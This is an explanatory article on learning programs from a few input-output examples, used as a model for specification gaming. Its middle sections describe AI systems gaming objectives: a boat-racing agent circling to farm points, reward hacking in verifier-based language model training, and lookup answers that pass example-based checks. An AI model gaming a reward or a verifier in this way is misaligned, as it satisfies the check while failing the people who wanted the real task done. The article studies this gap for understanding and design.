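# Programs learned from a few examples as a model for specification gaming

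## What is learning a program from examples, and what is specification gaming?

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of computer programs from a description of what they should do. In program synthesis from examples, also known as programming by example, the description consists of a few inputs, each paired with the output the user wants. For example, a spreadsheet user might type "Smith, J." beside "John Smith" and let the software fill in the rest of the column. The research behind such tools belongs to a field called inductive programming. Specification gaming is a term from AI safety for behaviour that satisfies a stated objective without achieving what its author wanted. Both subjects concern the gap between what a person wants and the part of it that a machine can check.

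### Learning a program from examples

*Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) characterizes a synthesizer by how users express the task, which programs it searches, and how it searches them. A user could express the task as a logical formula relating inputs to outputs. A complete formula specifies exactly what the program must do, but writing one is often as much work as writing the program. Examples are far easier to write, but they leave much of the program's behavior unspecified.

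*Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses the example of the factorial function, which multiplies a whole number by every positive whole number below it. A user who wants factorial might supply the single example 6 → 720. A program that multiplies the input by 120, adds 714 to it, or ignores it and prints 720 would also fit. The user could narrow the possibilities by also showing the working, 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which researchers call programming by demonstration. In programming by example, the synthesizer gets only the input and the output.

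The programs a synthesizer can return also depend on its program language, the set of programs it may write. Designers define this set with a grammar or a list of building blocks, and they usually keep it much smaller than a general language such as Python. Ordinary arithmetic is one such language. It can express the tip on a restaurant bill, as Solar-Lezama points out, but not the smallest number in a list.

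A well-chosen language makes it easier for the user to specify a program with examples. Solar-Lezama describes a small list language whose programs can do little besides sort, cut, join and measure lists, find the position of a zero, add one to a number, and call themselves on a shorter list. In that language, the shortest program that fits the single example [1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8] → [8,7,6,5,4,3,2,1] correctly reverses any list. In Python, infinitely many programs fit the same example, including one that just prints the eight output numbers.

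The *intended program* is the program whose behaviour the user wants on all inputs, including those the synthesizer never sees. Two programs with different text but identical outputs count as the same program. A *consistent program* gives the right output on every example supplied. A *spurious program* is a consistent program that differs from the intended program on some other input. A synthesizer can test whether a candidate is consistent by running it on the examples, but it cannot test whether the candidate is the intended program, because the intended program exists only in the user's head, and often only in part. Gulwani and colleagues observe that users frequently do not imagine the whole scope of what they want until they start working with a programmer or a synthesizer.

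### A small example

Suppose a user wants a program that returns the largest number in a list and gives one example, [3,1,2] → 3. "Return the largest element" fits the example. So does "return the first element", because the list begins with its largest number, and so does "return the length", because the list has three entries. The user then adds a second example, [1,5] → 5. "Return the first element" would give 1 and "return the length" would give 2, so neither fits the new example.

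Other programs besides "largest element" still fit both examples. One just stores the two answers, returning 3 for [3,1,2] and 5 for [1,5]. Another returns the larger of the list's first and last elements. These programs differ from the intended one only on inputs outside the examples, such as [2,7,4].

| Program | Output on [3,1,2] (wanted: 3) | Output on [1,5] (wanted: 5) | Output on [2,7,4] (not supplied; wanted: 7) |
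|---|---|---|---|
| First element | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Length | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Largest element | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Larger of first and last | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Stored answers | 3 | 5 | none |

If the user now adds [2,7,4] → 7, the program that compares the ends fails, while the stored-answers program needs only one more line. Any further example can be added the same way. Writing the stored-answers program requires a language that can test for a particular list and return a particular number. Such a program gives a *lookup answer*, which lists the outputs of the examples instead of giving the rule the user wanted.

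Working systems fail in the same way as this toy case. Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, asked people to write examples of simple list operations for several synthesizers to learn from. One participant, teaching "return the last element", supplied two lists of four elements each. A synthesizer learned "return the fourth element", which fits both lists and is simpler to express than the intended program.

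More examples would have helped, but users will not supply many, and a synthesizer normally has far more than two candidate programs to choose from. Gulwani and colleagues estimate that millions of programs could be consistent with "John Smith" → "Smith, J.". A synthesizer therefore also needs a *ranking*, a rule for preferring one consistent program to another. The rule often favours the shorter program.

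### From LISP to Excel

The field began in the 1970s. Earlier synthesizers had built a proof from a complete formal specification and extracted the program from the proof, but the specification was often as complicated as the program, so some researchers turned to examples. In 1977 Summers, in *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples*, described THESYS, a system that built recursive programs (programs that call themselves) in LISP, a language then common in AI research. THESYS worked out the computation behind each example, derived conditions for choosing between cases, and looked for a recurrence that linked the computations. Shapiro (1981), in *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts*, took a more general approach modeled on Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which a theory stands as a conjecture until some fact refutes it. Interest rose again in the mid-1990s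 and faded when the methods proved too weak for practical use. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, presented the small text-manipulation language behind FlashFill, the Excel feature that handles cases like "John Smith", and an algorithm that finds programs in a fraction of a second. According to Microsoft's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, the feature generalizes the user's examples into a small program and runs it on the remaining rows. Schmid, Verbruggen and Niemann, in *Approaches and Applications of Inductive Programming*, report from a seminar in late 2025 that the field's attention has recently moved to large language models that write programs from prompts.

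Shapiro's ideas also helped to shape *inductive logic programming*, the branch of the field that learns logical rules from positive and negative examples. It represents data as logical rules and learns relations (Cropper, 2020, *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*), whereas most machine learning keeps data in tables and learns functions. The learner receives background knowledge B, a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻. It searches for a hypothesis H, also a set of rules, such that B and H together imply every example in E⁺ and none in E⁻.

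*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives a small task of this type. The background knowledge is that train 0 has a red car and train 1 has a blue car. The positive example is train 0, which goes east, and the negative example is train 1, which goes west. The rule "a train goes east if it has a red car" meets both conditions. So does the bare statement "train 0 goes east", but this is a lookup answer written in logic and yields no prediction about any other train.

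### Specification gaming

The usual definition of specification gaming comes from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), who describe it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples by then. The cases they discuss come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get as much of a numerical reward as it can.

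OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in which an agent was trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but gives no direct reward for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

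Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task, not a malfunction in the learning algorithm. They add that finding a loophole is good news for someone who only wants algorithms that score well. They also warn that the specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a stronger learner may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would not.

Much of this also applies to the synthesizer that returned "fourth element", which searched for a simple program that fitted the examples and found one. Whether the result counts as specification gaming is less clear. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced a master list of cases, includes evolutionary algorithms that exploit their fitness function (the score by which they select candidates), so the term does not require reinforcement learning. But the post reserves the term for behaviours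 that are clearly hacks, as opposed to solutions that are just not very good. The stored-answers program is easier to see as a hack than "fourth element", which looks more like a wrong guess.

*Reward hacking* is specification gaming in which the stated objective is a reward signal, as it was for the boat. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes its signature as average reward rising while performance on the intended task declines.

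*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent trained on a correct specification competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. If CoastRunners had rewarded only finishing the course, the agent might still have learned to follow the leading boat, which always took the correct route in training. On a new track where the leading boat went the wrong way, the agent would skilfully follow it.

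*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, trains a language model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, called a *verifier*. The verifier might compare the model's final number with the known solution to a mathematics problem, or run the model's code against a set of tests. Helff and colleagues describe RLVR as the dominant method for scaling up reasoning in language models.

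RLVR closely connects the two subjects because a verifier can be little more than a set of examples. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a verifier which runs only visible tests can reward code that does not implement the intended function. When each test is an input with its expected output, code that passes them all is a consistent program in the sense above, and it is spurious if it gives wrong outputs for other inputs. Similarly, in the train task, a verifier that checks only the labels of the given trains will accept both the rule about red cars and a list of the trains that go east.

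In both settings, someone writes a check that covers less than they care about, and the learner returns something that passes it. It is less clear how similar the two are in how they find that answer, since a synthesizer searches a fixed program language while training adjusts a neural network. A wrong program learned from [3,1,2] → 3 and [1,5] → 5 might also be closer to goal misgeneralization than to specification gaming, because both examples are correct, whereas the points in CoastRunners rewarded the wrong thing.

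## Why do many different programs fit the same few examples?

An example specifies a program's output for only one input. A few examples rule out most possible programs but usually still leave an enormous number, which depends on the language the programs are written in. The program the synthesizer returns depends partly on whether there is any way to check a candidate besides the examples.

### Counting the functions that fit

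Let X be the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs, with sizes |X| and |Y|. A function from X to Y assigns one of |Y| outputs to each of the |X| inputs, so there are |Y|^|X| functions. Examples for m different inputs fix m of these outputs, so |Y|^(|X|−m) functions still fit.

Suppose the inputs are three bits, such as 000 or 110, and the output is yes or no. There are eight possible inputs and therefore 2^8 = 256 possible functions. A user wants "majority", which answers yes when at least two of the bits are 1, and gives three examples: 000 → no, 110 → yes and 111 → yes. The examples don't specify the output for the other five inputs, so 2^5 = 32 functions fit. One of them is majority, and the 31 wrong ones include "is the first bit 1?" and "are the first two bits both 1?"

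The 32 functions split evenly on each of the five open inputs, so they don't indicate which output is right. On 011, for example, 16 return yes and 16 return no. Each further example halves the number of functions that fit, so it takes all eight examples to rule out everything but majority, and by then the user has written out the whole function.

The problem is worse when the inputs are lists or strings, because there are infinitely many of them. For any input outside a finite set of examples, the program "if the input is this one, return something wrong; otherwise run the intended program" fits every example. Each such input gives a different program, so in any language that can express these exceptions, including Python, a finite set of examples always leaves infinitely many spurious programs.

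### Restricting the program language

A synthesizer considers only the functions that its program language can express. For example, a language for three-bit inputs might have just six programs, each returning one of the three bits or its opposite (with 1 meaning yes). In this language, only "return the first bit" fits the two examples 100 → yes and 111 → yes, whereas 64 functions would fit them in the full language. But the small language cannot express majority. Its programs "return the first bit" and "return the second bit" both fit the three examples above, and both are wrong.

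*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) connects synthesis to the teaching dimension from learning theory. This is the number of examples a helpful teacher needs to single out the program in the language that is hardest to single out. It is 2 for the six-program language and 8 for the full set of 256 functions. With fewer examples, a synthesizer might still guess the right program, but the examples would not always rule out the alternatives.

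Even a small language can have a large teaching dimension. Consider a language with nine programs, consisting of "always no" and, for each of the eight inputs, a program that outputs yes only on that input. Each example of "always no" eliminates only one competitor, so the teacher needs all eight examples, as many as in the full language. This is the maximum for nine programs, because the teaching dimension can never exceed the number of programs minus one. Programs that differ from the intended one on a single input are hard to exclude even when there are few of them.

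The number of possible outputs also limits how many programs a few examples can tell apart. If Y is the set of possible outputs, m inputs divide the programs of a language into at most |Y|^m groups, where programs in the same group give the same outputs on all m inputs. With yes/no outputs, three inputs make at most eight groups. A list or a string can take far more values, so one example can separate far more programs. This is why a single example was enough to identify list reversal in Solar-Lezama's small list language.

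Millions of programs might fit "John Smith" → "Smith, J.", as a simplified language illustrates. Suppose a program builds its output one character at a time, either typing each character as a constant or copying it from a position in the input. It must type the comma and the full stop, because they do not occur in "John Smith", but it can type or copy each of the other seven characters. To copy the "S", it could describe the position as the sixth character, the fifth from the end, the first after the space or the second capital letter. With four such descriptions per character, plus the option of typing it, there are 5^7 = 78,125 programs. With seven descriptions there are about two million. Because the choices multiply, a few more ways to describe each position add a great many programs.

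### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Some tasks come with a complete specification, and then a machine can look for the examples that matter. In 2006, Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, described a loop that does this. Researchers now call the method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. It alternates between a learner, which sees only examples, and an oracle, which can check a program against the full specification:

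1. The learner proposes a program that fits all the examples collected so far.
2. The oracle checks whether the program meets the specification on every input.
3. If the program fails on some input, the oracle returns that input as a counterexample. The learner adds it to the examples and proposes again.
4. If the oracle proves that no such input exists, the loop ends with a correct program.

In the earlier task of finding the largest number in a list, the specification could be "the output occurs in the list, and no entry is larger". This is enough to check an answer but doesn't give a way to compute one. Starting from [3,1,2] → 3, the learner might propose "return the first element". The oracle replies with [1,5], where the answer should be 5. The learner then tries "return the larger of the first and last elements", and the oracle replies with [2,7,4]. The learner proposes "return the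 largest element", and the oracle finds no counterexample. Without the oracle, the user would have had to think of those two lists.

In the 2006 system, the programmer writes a partial program with holes, and the synthesizer fills them with constants. One solver for logical formulas searches for constants that give the right output on the inputs collected so far. A second searches for an input on which the completed program and the specification disagree, and any such input is added to the collection. The loop must end because inputs of a fixed size are finite in number, and each can appear as a counterexample at most once.

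In practice the loop ended much sooner. One benchmark, an error-detecting code, had more than four billion possible 32-bit inputs and 8,192 unknown bits in the program, and the loop needed 511 rounds. A version with 512 unknown bits needed 25. Solar-Lezama and colleagues concluded that the number of counterexamples grows with the number of unknown bits, not the number of possible inputs. One benchmark in their data, which computes parity (whether the number of 1s is odd), is a partial exception. Its program had 45 unknown bits throughout, but the rounds rose from 4 to 24 as the inputs grew from 4 bits to 32. The number of possible inputs grew far more than the number of rounds.

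The loop always ends for a finite program language if each counterexample eliminates at least one candidate. Jha and Seshia note that there is no such guarantee for an infinite language. They also proved that an oracle that always returns the smallest counterexample does not enlarge the set of programs the learner can eventually find.

Earlier work on learning languages from examples found similar limits. In 1967 Gold asked whether a learner given an endless stream of example strings would eventually settle on the right grammar. According to Jha and Seshia's summary of the results, no learner can do this for all regular languages, or for the broader context-free and context-sensitive classes, if it sees only strings that belong to the language. One difficulty is that such strings never rule out a grammar that allows too much.

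Input/output examples are more informative, because each pair also rules out every other output for that input. Suppose a learner goes through a list of programs that always halt and keeps the earliest one that fits the examples so far. If every input eventually appears, each wrong program ahead of the first correct one will eventually fail on an example, and the learner will settle on a correct program. But if there are infinitely many inputs, the learner may never be able to tell from the examples that its program is correct.

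A spreadsheet user has no complete specification to give an oracle. Jha and Seshia describe a variant for such cases, in which the synthesizer looks for two programs that both fit the examples but give different outputs on some other input. It then asks for the correct output on that input, which someone who knows the intended behaviour has to supply. The answer eliminates at least one of the two programs.

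### Measuring the potential for overfitting

In machine learning, a model overfits when it fits the data it has seen but fails on new data. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to CEGIS tools that receive a logical specification and a grammar of allowed programs. It defines the "potential for overfitting", Ω, as the number of expressions in the grammar that fit a given set of examples but violate the specification. If Ω is zero, the learner cannot pick a wrong program. If a language has exactly one expression for each of the 256 three-bit functions, Ω is 31 after any three examples. Most grammars allow several expressions for the same function, and Ω counts each one separately.

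The definition needs a specification that goes beyond the examples. Padhi and colleagues therefore say it does not apply to programming by example, where the examples are the whole specification and every program that fits them satisfies it. If the intended program replaces the written specification, Ω is the number of spurious programs, and the counting arguments still hold.

Padhi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of examples, enlarging the language cannot reduce Ω, the number of expressions that fit the examples but violate the specification. This is because the larger grammar contains every expression in the smaller one, including all the wrong ones that fit the examples. Gulwani and colleagues had advised keeping the language small enough to search efficiently, and this result gives designers a second reason to keep it small. A larger language will not necessarily make the learner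 choose a wrong program more often, because it may contain a correct program that the smaller one lacked, and the choice also depends on the ranking.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

A no-free-lunch theorem states that no learner is best at everything. The version for finite sets of inputs and outputs concerns how many counterexamples a CEGIS learner needs. Padhi and colleagues prove that if a language can express more than

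Σ (from i = 0 to m) of |X|! · |Y|^i / (|X| − i)!

different functions, then for every learner there is some target in the language that it cannot find with m counterexamples, however helpfully the oracle chooses them. A different learner can find the same target, for instance one that always proposes it first.

The sum counts the possible histories of the loop. For three-bit inputs and m = 2, there is one history with no counterexamples. There are 8 × 2 = 16 histories with one counterexample, since it can involve any of eight inputs and either output. There are 16 × 14 = 224 with two counterexamples, since the second must use a different input. The total is 1 + 16 + 224 = 241. The theorem assumes a deterministic learner, which always makes the same proposal after the same history, so it can propose at most 241 different functions. The full language has 256, so there are at least 15 functions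 the learner can never propose.

With three counterexamples the sum rises to 2,929, so the theorem no longer implies anything about a language of 256 functions. Yet 31 wrong functions still fit any three examples. The theorem concerns whether a learner could find the right program given the best possible counterexamples, perhaps by a lucky guess, while the count of 31 is the number of wrong functions the examples fail to exclude.

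Another theorem shows that if a language can express more than |X|! · |Y|^m / (m! · (|X| − m)!) functions, it contains a target for which Ω is above zero for every set of m examples. This threshold is the number of possible sets of m examples, which is 28 × 4 = 112 for m = 2 in the three-bit case. If every function had a pair of examples that fitted it and no other function, the language could contain at most 112 functions. It contains 256, so some function has no such pair. In the terms used by Jha and Seshia, the teaching dimension is greater than two.

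For m = 3 this threshold is 448, so the theorem again gives no result for the full language, where direct counting gives a stronger answer. The theorem is useful because it applies to any language with enough functions, whatever those functions are.

Padhi and colleagues also give versions of both theorems for infinite sets of inputs, but these require a language that can express uncountably many functions. They do not apply to ordinary programming languages, which can express only countably many because each program is a finite text in a finite alphabet. The argument from exceptions is more informative for ordinary languages, because a language whose programs can treat one unseen input differently always contains a spurious program.

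### What happened when the language grew

To see whether this matters in practice, Padhi and colleagues ran five synthesis tools with quite different search methods on 180 benchmarks, using six grammars and allowing 30 minutes per run. Each benchmark asked for a loop invariant, a statement about a loop's variables that is true before the loop starts, stays true after every pass, and is strong enough to prove that the loop ends with the right result. Software verification relies on loop invariants, and a tool can check a proposed invariant completely, so it can serve as the oracle in CEGIS.

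The smallest grammar allowed only equality comparisons between whole numbers, combined with "and", "or" and "not". Each larger grammar added operations to the one before it. As the grammars grew, every tool failed on more benchmarks that it could solve with a smaller one. For example, when the grammar gained multiplication by a constant, the tool CVC4 failed on 21 benchmarks that it had solved with at least one smaller grammar.

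These failures could reflect only a longer search. To distinguish this from overfitting, the researchers counted the counterexample rounds in one of the tools, LoopInvGen. They compared pairs of successful runs on the same benchmark with different grammars. The run with the richer grammar was slower in 65 percent of pairs. Among these slower runs, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67 percent, rose in 27 percent and fell in 6 percent. When the number stays the same, the larger search space probably caused the slowdown. When it rises, the learner has proposed more wrong programs that fit its examples, which is what overfitting means here.

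So overfitting was a secondary cause of the slowdowns in this tool. The comparison leaves out failed runs, because nobody knows how many rounds they would have needed. It therefore cannot show how much overfitting contributed to the failures.

In one benchmark that shows the effect, a loop counts x up from 0 to n. A second variable, y, starts at m and goes up by one on each pass once x has exceeded m. The tool must find an invariant that proves y equals n at the end.

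| Grammar | What it adds | Time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | Equality | Failed | – |
| Intervals | Greater than, less than | 0.32 s | 19 |
| Octagons | Addition and subtraction | 2.49 s | 57 |
| Polyhedra | Multiplication by a constant | 2.48 s | 57 |
| Polynomials | Multiplication of variables | 55.3 s | 76 |
| Peano | Division and remainder | 68.0 s | 88 |

The smallest grammar could not express an answer. Once a grammar could express one, any further operations were unnecessary, and the number of rounds rose from 19 to 88 as they were added. LoopInvGen found the same invariant with the Polyhedra and Peano grammars, but needed about 30 more rounds with Peano. It builds an invariant from smaller pieces, and in round 28 with Peano it proposed the piece "y = 1, or y = 0, or m < 1, or x²y > 1", which fitted the examples collected up to then but had little to do with how the loop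 works. With Polyhedra, by round 57 it had found "y = m, or x is at least as large as both m and y", which is part of the final answer.

### Running several grammars in parallel

Padhi and colleagues propose a remedy based on ensemble methods in machine learning, which combine several learners to reduce overfitting. Their framework, PLearn, runs copies of a synthesizer in parallel on the same problem, each with a different grammar. For a problem posed in the Polyhedra grammar, it would start four copies, one each for Equalities, Intervals, Octagons and Polyhedra. It returns the first solution that any copy finds. Every program in a smaller grammar also belongs to the original one, so the original grammar always allows the solution. For any given set of examples, Ω in each copy is no larger than with the original grammar.

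Without PLearn, failures first fell as the grammars grew, because more problems became solvable, and then rose again. With PLearn, all five tools failed less often at a given grammar level, and failures tended to keep falling as the grammars grew. The tools could use the extra operations when a problem required them and largely avoid their drawbacks otherwise.

Running six copies uses a lot of computing power, so the researchers also built a version that explores all the grammars in a single process. It searches each combination of grammar and program size in turn, starting with those estimated to contain the fewest programs. The rough estimate is the number of building blocks raised to the power of the program's size, so programs of size 2 from a grammar with ten building blocks (10² = 100) come before programs of size 5 from a grammar with three (3⁵ = 243). It never considers the same expression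 twice. With the richest grammar, PLearn typically used about five and a half times as much total computing time as this version. On the invariant problems from a 2018 synthesis competition, the new version solved 117 in 429 seconds, while the winning entry solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

PLearn can safely accept the first solution because the oracle has checked it against the full specification. If there were only a few examples to check against, a copy with a small grammar might finish first with a spurious program, and nothing would reject it. In the majority example, a copy using the six-program language would quickly return "the first bit". Starting with small grammars may still help on average. Padhi and colleagues cite work by Inala and Singh on programming by example, in which searching through increasingly rich grammars took significantly fewer examples to find programs that generalized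 well.

### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

The no-free-lunch theorems are about worst cases. They guarantee that a given learner fails on some target, but they don't specify which target or how often anyone would want it. In the three-bit example, a learner with two counterexamples misses at least 15 functions, but its designer could make these ones that nobody is likely to ask for. People want majority, parity or the first bit much more often than an arbitrary table of yeses and noes.

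If tasks were drawn evenly from all 256 functions, each open input would be equally likely to require yes or no, whatever the examples showed, so no learner could predict the answer better than chance. Real tasks are not drawn evenly, so a learner whose language and ranking suit the tasks people bring can often succeed with a few examples, even though many wrong programs also fit them.

Ω also counts all incorrect programs equally, whether they fail on one input in a billion or store the examples and fail on everything else. This suits verification, where a single failing input makes an invariant useless. But machine learning usually tolerates a small error rate, and a spreadsheet user might never come across the one name that a nearly correct program gets wrong. A large Ω therefore shows that many incorrect programs fit the examples, but not how likely an error is or how much it would matter.

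## How does a program learner choose among the programs that fit?

When several programs fit the examples, the synthesizer's ranking decides which one the user gets. In the simplest synthesizers, the ranking is the order of the search. Others collect every program that fits and then score them. Both kinds have traditionally favoured short programs. This often works, but when the examples are few and the rule is complicated, a program that lists the example answers can be shorter than one that computes the rule.

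### Searching in order of size

An enumerative search runs the programs in its language on the examples one by one. Usually it starts with the smallest programs and combines them into larger ones. If it stops at the first program that fits, it returns one of the shortest that fit.

Suppose the user wants the largest number in a list, and the language has six building blocks: the input list x, "first", "last", "length", "sort" (in ascending order) and "larger", which returns the larger of two numbers. The size of a program is the number of blocks in it, and the search goes through programs of equal size in alphabetical order. Given only [3,1,2] → 3, the search rejects x, which is a list, then tries first(x), gets 3 and stops. The program length(x) is the same size and also gives 3, so the search chose first(x) only because it comes earlier in the alphabet.

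When the user adds [1,5] → 5, the search starts again:

| Size | Program | Output on [3,1,2] (wanted: 3) | Output on [1,5] (wanted: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | [3,1,2] | [1,5] |
| 2 | first(x) | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | last(x) | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | length(x) | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | sort(x) | [1,2,3] | [1,5] |
| 3 | first(sort(x)) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | last(sort(x)) | 3 | 5 |

The last program fits both examples and is correct for every list, because sorting puts the largest number at the end. The search never reaches larger(first(x), last(x)), which also fits but has five blocks.

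Popper, an inductive logic programming system, also tries smaller programs before larger ones, but uses each failure to narrow the search. If a program covers none of the positive examples, Popper discards every more specific version of it, since those cannot cover any either (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026, *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*). The program it returns is provably the smallest that fits.

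Enumeration becomes slow in large languages. In *Programming by Examples* (2017), Gulwani and Jain attribute this to the number of constants a search has to start from. They combine enumeration with a search that works backwards from the output. For example, to build "Smith, J." by joining two strings, the synthesizer can split the output into "Smith" and ", J.", look for a program that produces each part, and do the same for the other possible splits.

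### Storing every program that fits

A search that stops at the first fit never compares the alternatives. To compare them, the synthesizer has to store them all, and there can be up to 10²⁰ in data-cleaning tasks, according to Gulwani and colleagues. A *version space algebra* is a data structure that can hold such a set because it stores the choices that make up the programs instead of each whole program. In the simplified language for "John Smith" → "Smith, J.", there were five ways to produce each of seven characters. These combine into 78,125 programs, but the synthesizer only needs to store 7 × 5 = 35 options.

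The structure has three kinds of node. Leaf nodes list programs individually, and union nodes combine sets of programs. Join nodes represent all the programs made by applying an operation to every combination of parts. If there are 1,000 ways to describe where a piece of text starts and 1,000 ways to describe where it ends, one join node can represent the million resulting programs by storing only the 2,000 descriptions.

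*Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes how FlashFill also saves space when storing the ways to cut up an output. "Mr. Roger" has nine characters, so it can be cut into consecutive pieces in 2⁸ = 256 ways. FlashFill builds a graph with ten points, one at each end of the text and one between each pair of neighbouring characters. An arrow from one point to a later one represents the text between them and stores every expression that produces that text. The graph has 45 arrows, and each path from the first point to the last gives a way of building the output.

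When the user supplies another example, the synthesizer builds a second structure and intersects it with the first. Suppose the new example is "Peter Jones" → "Jones, P.". Of the five ways to produce the "S" in "Smith", two fail to produce the "J" in "Jones", namely typing the letter "S" and copying the sixth character. Copying the fifth character from the end, the first after the space or the second capital letter still works. The time the intersection takes depends on the size of the structures, not on the number of programs they represent.

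The synthesizer can also find the highest-ranked program without listing the rest. If each piece of a program adds its own amount to the score, finding the best program is like finding the shortest route through the graph.

### Hand-written and learned rankings

FlashFill first ranked programs by a set of hand-written preferences. It favoured programs that joined fewer pieces, used simpler patterns, and located text by a pattern instead of a fixed position. Gulwani and Jain found two principles useful in many domains, which are to prefer small expressions and to prefer expressions with few constants.

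Such preferences can conflict. One Excel user wanted to turn "Roger" into "Mr. Roger", and more than ten million FlashFill programs fit this example. Some insert the "r" in "Mr." as fixed text, while others copy it from "Roger" and fail on the next name. A preference for fixed text when the piece is short would solve this. But another user wanted to turn "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", where the program has to copy the single letter "M".

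Singh and Gulwani therefore learned a ranking from data. They collected 175 tasks, each with five examples, from the Excel team and help forums. In different runs, they trained on 20, 30 or 40 percent of the tasks and tested on the rest. For each training example, they computed all the programs that fit it, then labelled each program correct if it fit all five examples for the task and incorrect otherwise. A program's score was a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a piece, whether its neighbours were constants, and how often people used a given position pattern.

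The user needs only one correct program, so it does not matter if other correct programs rank low. For each example, the training objective was

sign(highest score of an incorrect program − highest score of a correct program)

This equals 1 when an incorrect program comes first and −1 when a correct one does. Singh and Gulwani replaced it with a smooth approximation so they could adjust the weights by gradient descent.

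In one run with 123 test tasks, the learned ranking found the intended program from a single example in 91 tasks (74 percent), while the hand-written ranking did so in none. With at most two examples, the learned ranking succeeded in 110 tasks and the hand-written one in 18. On average, the learned ranking needed 1.49 examples and the hand-written one 4.17. The learned ranking added about 20 milliseconds per task.

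Two years later Gulwani and Jain trained another ranking on about 75 tasks and tested it on 300. They compared it with choosing a program at random and with choosing the one with the fewest operators. The table shows the share of tasks in which the top-ranked program was correct.

| Ranking | One example | Two examples | Three examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 69.2% | 91.4% | 96.5% | 98.6% |
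| Shortest program | 2.4% | 77.5% | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| Random choice | 14.2% | 53.7% | 77.0% | 86.6% |

With one example, choosing the shortest program was worse than choosing at random. This is probably because a program can fit a single example by printing the desired output as a constant, which takes only one operator. Once the user supplies a second example with a different output, that program no longer fits, and the shortest program that does is a much better guess.

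### Ranking programs by what they do

Those rankings depended mainly on how a program is written. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (Ellis and Gulwani, 2017) instead ranks programs partly by what happens when they run. In one case it describes, a user wants to put "Dr." in front of each name in a column and gives the example "Rebecca" → "Dr. Rebecca". PROSE, a Microsoft library that grew out of FlashFill, chose a program that copied the "r" in "Dr." from the start of "Rebecca", so "Oliver" became "Do. Oliver".

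Two reasonable preferences had led to this program. It contained fewer constants than the intended one, and it took the first character of the input, which is a common operation. When Ellis and Gulwani trained a ranking on program structure alone, the ranking made the same mistake.

The program's execution trace, the record of its steps, contained a better clue. The program copied the first letter of "Rebecca" and then the whole name, so the two pieces overlapped. Programs people want seldom copy the same text twice, and a penalty for overlapping copies was enough to rank this one lower.

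The learner can also judge a program by its outputs on the rows for which the user has not supplied an answer, and a spreadsheet usually has many of these. In one task, the user turned "[CPT-00350" into "[CPT-00350]". A program that always adds a bracket fits this example, but a later row already reads "[CPT-115]", and the program would change it to "[CPT-115]]". The ranking checks the outputs for a common pattern and penalizes programs that produce outliers.

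Ellis and Gulwani tested these ideas on 447 tasks that transformed strings and 488 that extracted text from files:

| Ranking based on | String tasks correct | Extraction tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| Execution trace | 46.1% | – |
| Program structure | 57.9% | 49.9% |
| Outputs | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| All of these features | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| PROSE's hand-tuned ranking | 76.4% | 65.8% |

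The learned rankings were tested on tasks outside their training data, while PROSE's designers had tuned its ranking to these same tasks. The test measured only the choice among candidates, because the researchers supplied examples until the 1,000 best candidates included a correct program. One example was enough for 91 percent of the string tasks. Listing 1,000 candidates took about three seconds on average, compared with less than half a second for only the top one.

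In both kinds of task, outputs were a better guide than the program's text. But checking outputs can only catch mistakes that show up in the available rows. If every row in the spreadsheet had lacked its closing bracket, the two programs would have given identical outputs.

### The case for short programs

The general argument for preferring short programs is Occam's razor. Hocquette and Cropper, following Pedro Domingos, distinguish two versions. The first, which is widely accepted, is that if two programs generalize equally well, we should take the simpler one because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is that if two programs fit the training data equally well, the simpler one will probably generalize better. Hocquette and Cropper call the second version "generally incorrect".

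A mathematical argument does support a limited form of the second version. Suppose a program gives wrong outputs on a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that it fits m randomly drawn examples is (1 − ε)^m. If a language contains N programs, the chance that any program with an error rate of ε or more fits all the examples is at most N(1 − ε)^m. For a language with 2³⁰ programs (about a billion) and ε = 5 percent, this bound falls below 2 percent at 482 examples. Any program that fits that many examples is very likely to be right at least 95 percent of the time.

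Short programs need fewer examples because there are few of them. With a limit of 30 bits instead of 60, N is about a billion times smaller. But the argument works equally well for any set of a billion programs, long or short, as long as the designer fixes the set before seeing the examples. It also assumes that the examples come from the same source as the inputs the program will later receive. *SynGuar* (2021) tested two synthesizers with a guarantee of this type, and they needed about 197 and 357 examples on average to reach the same 5 and 2 percent limits, more than most spreadsheet users would supply.

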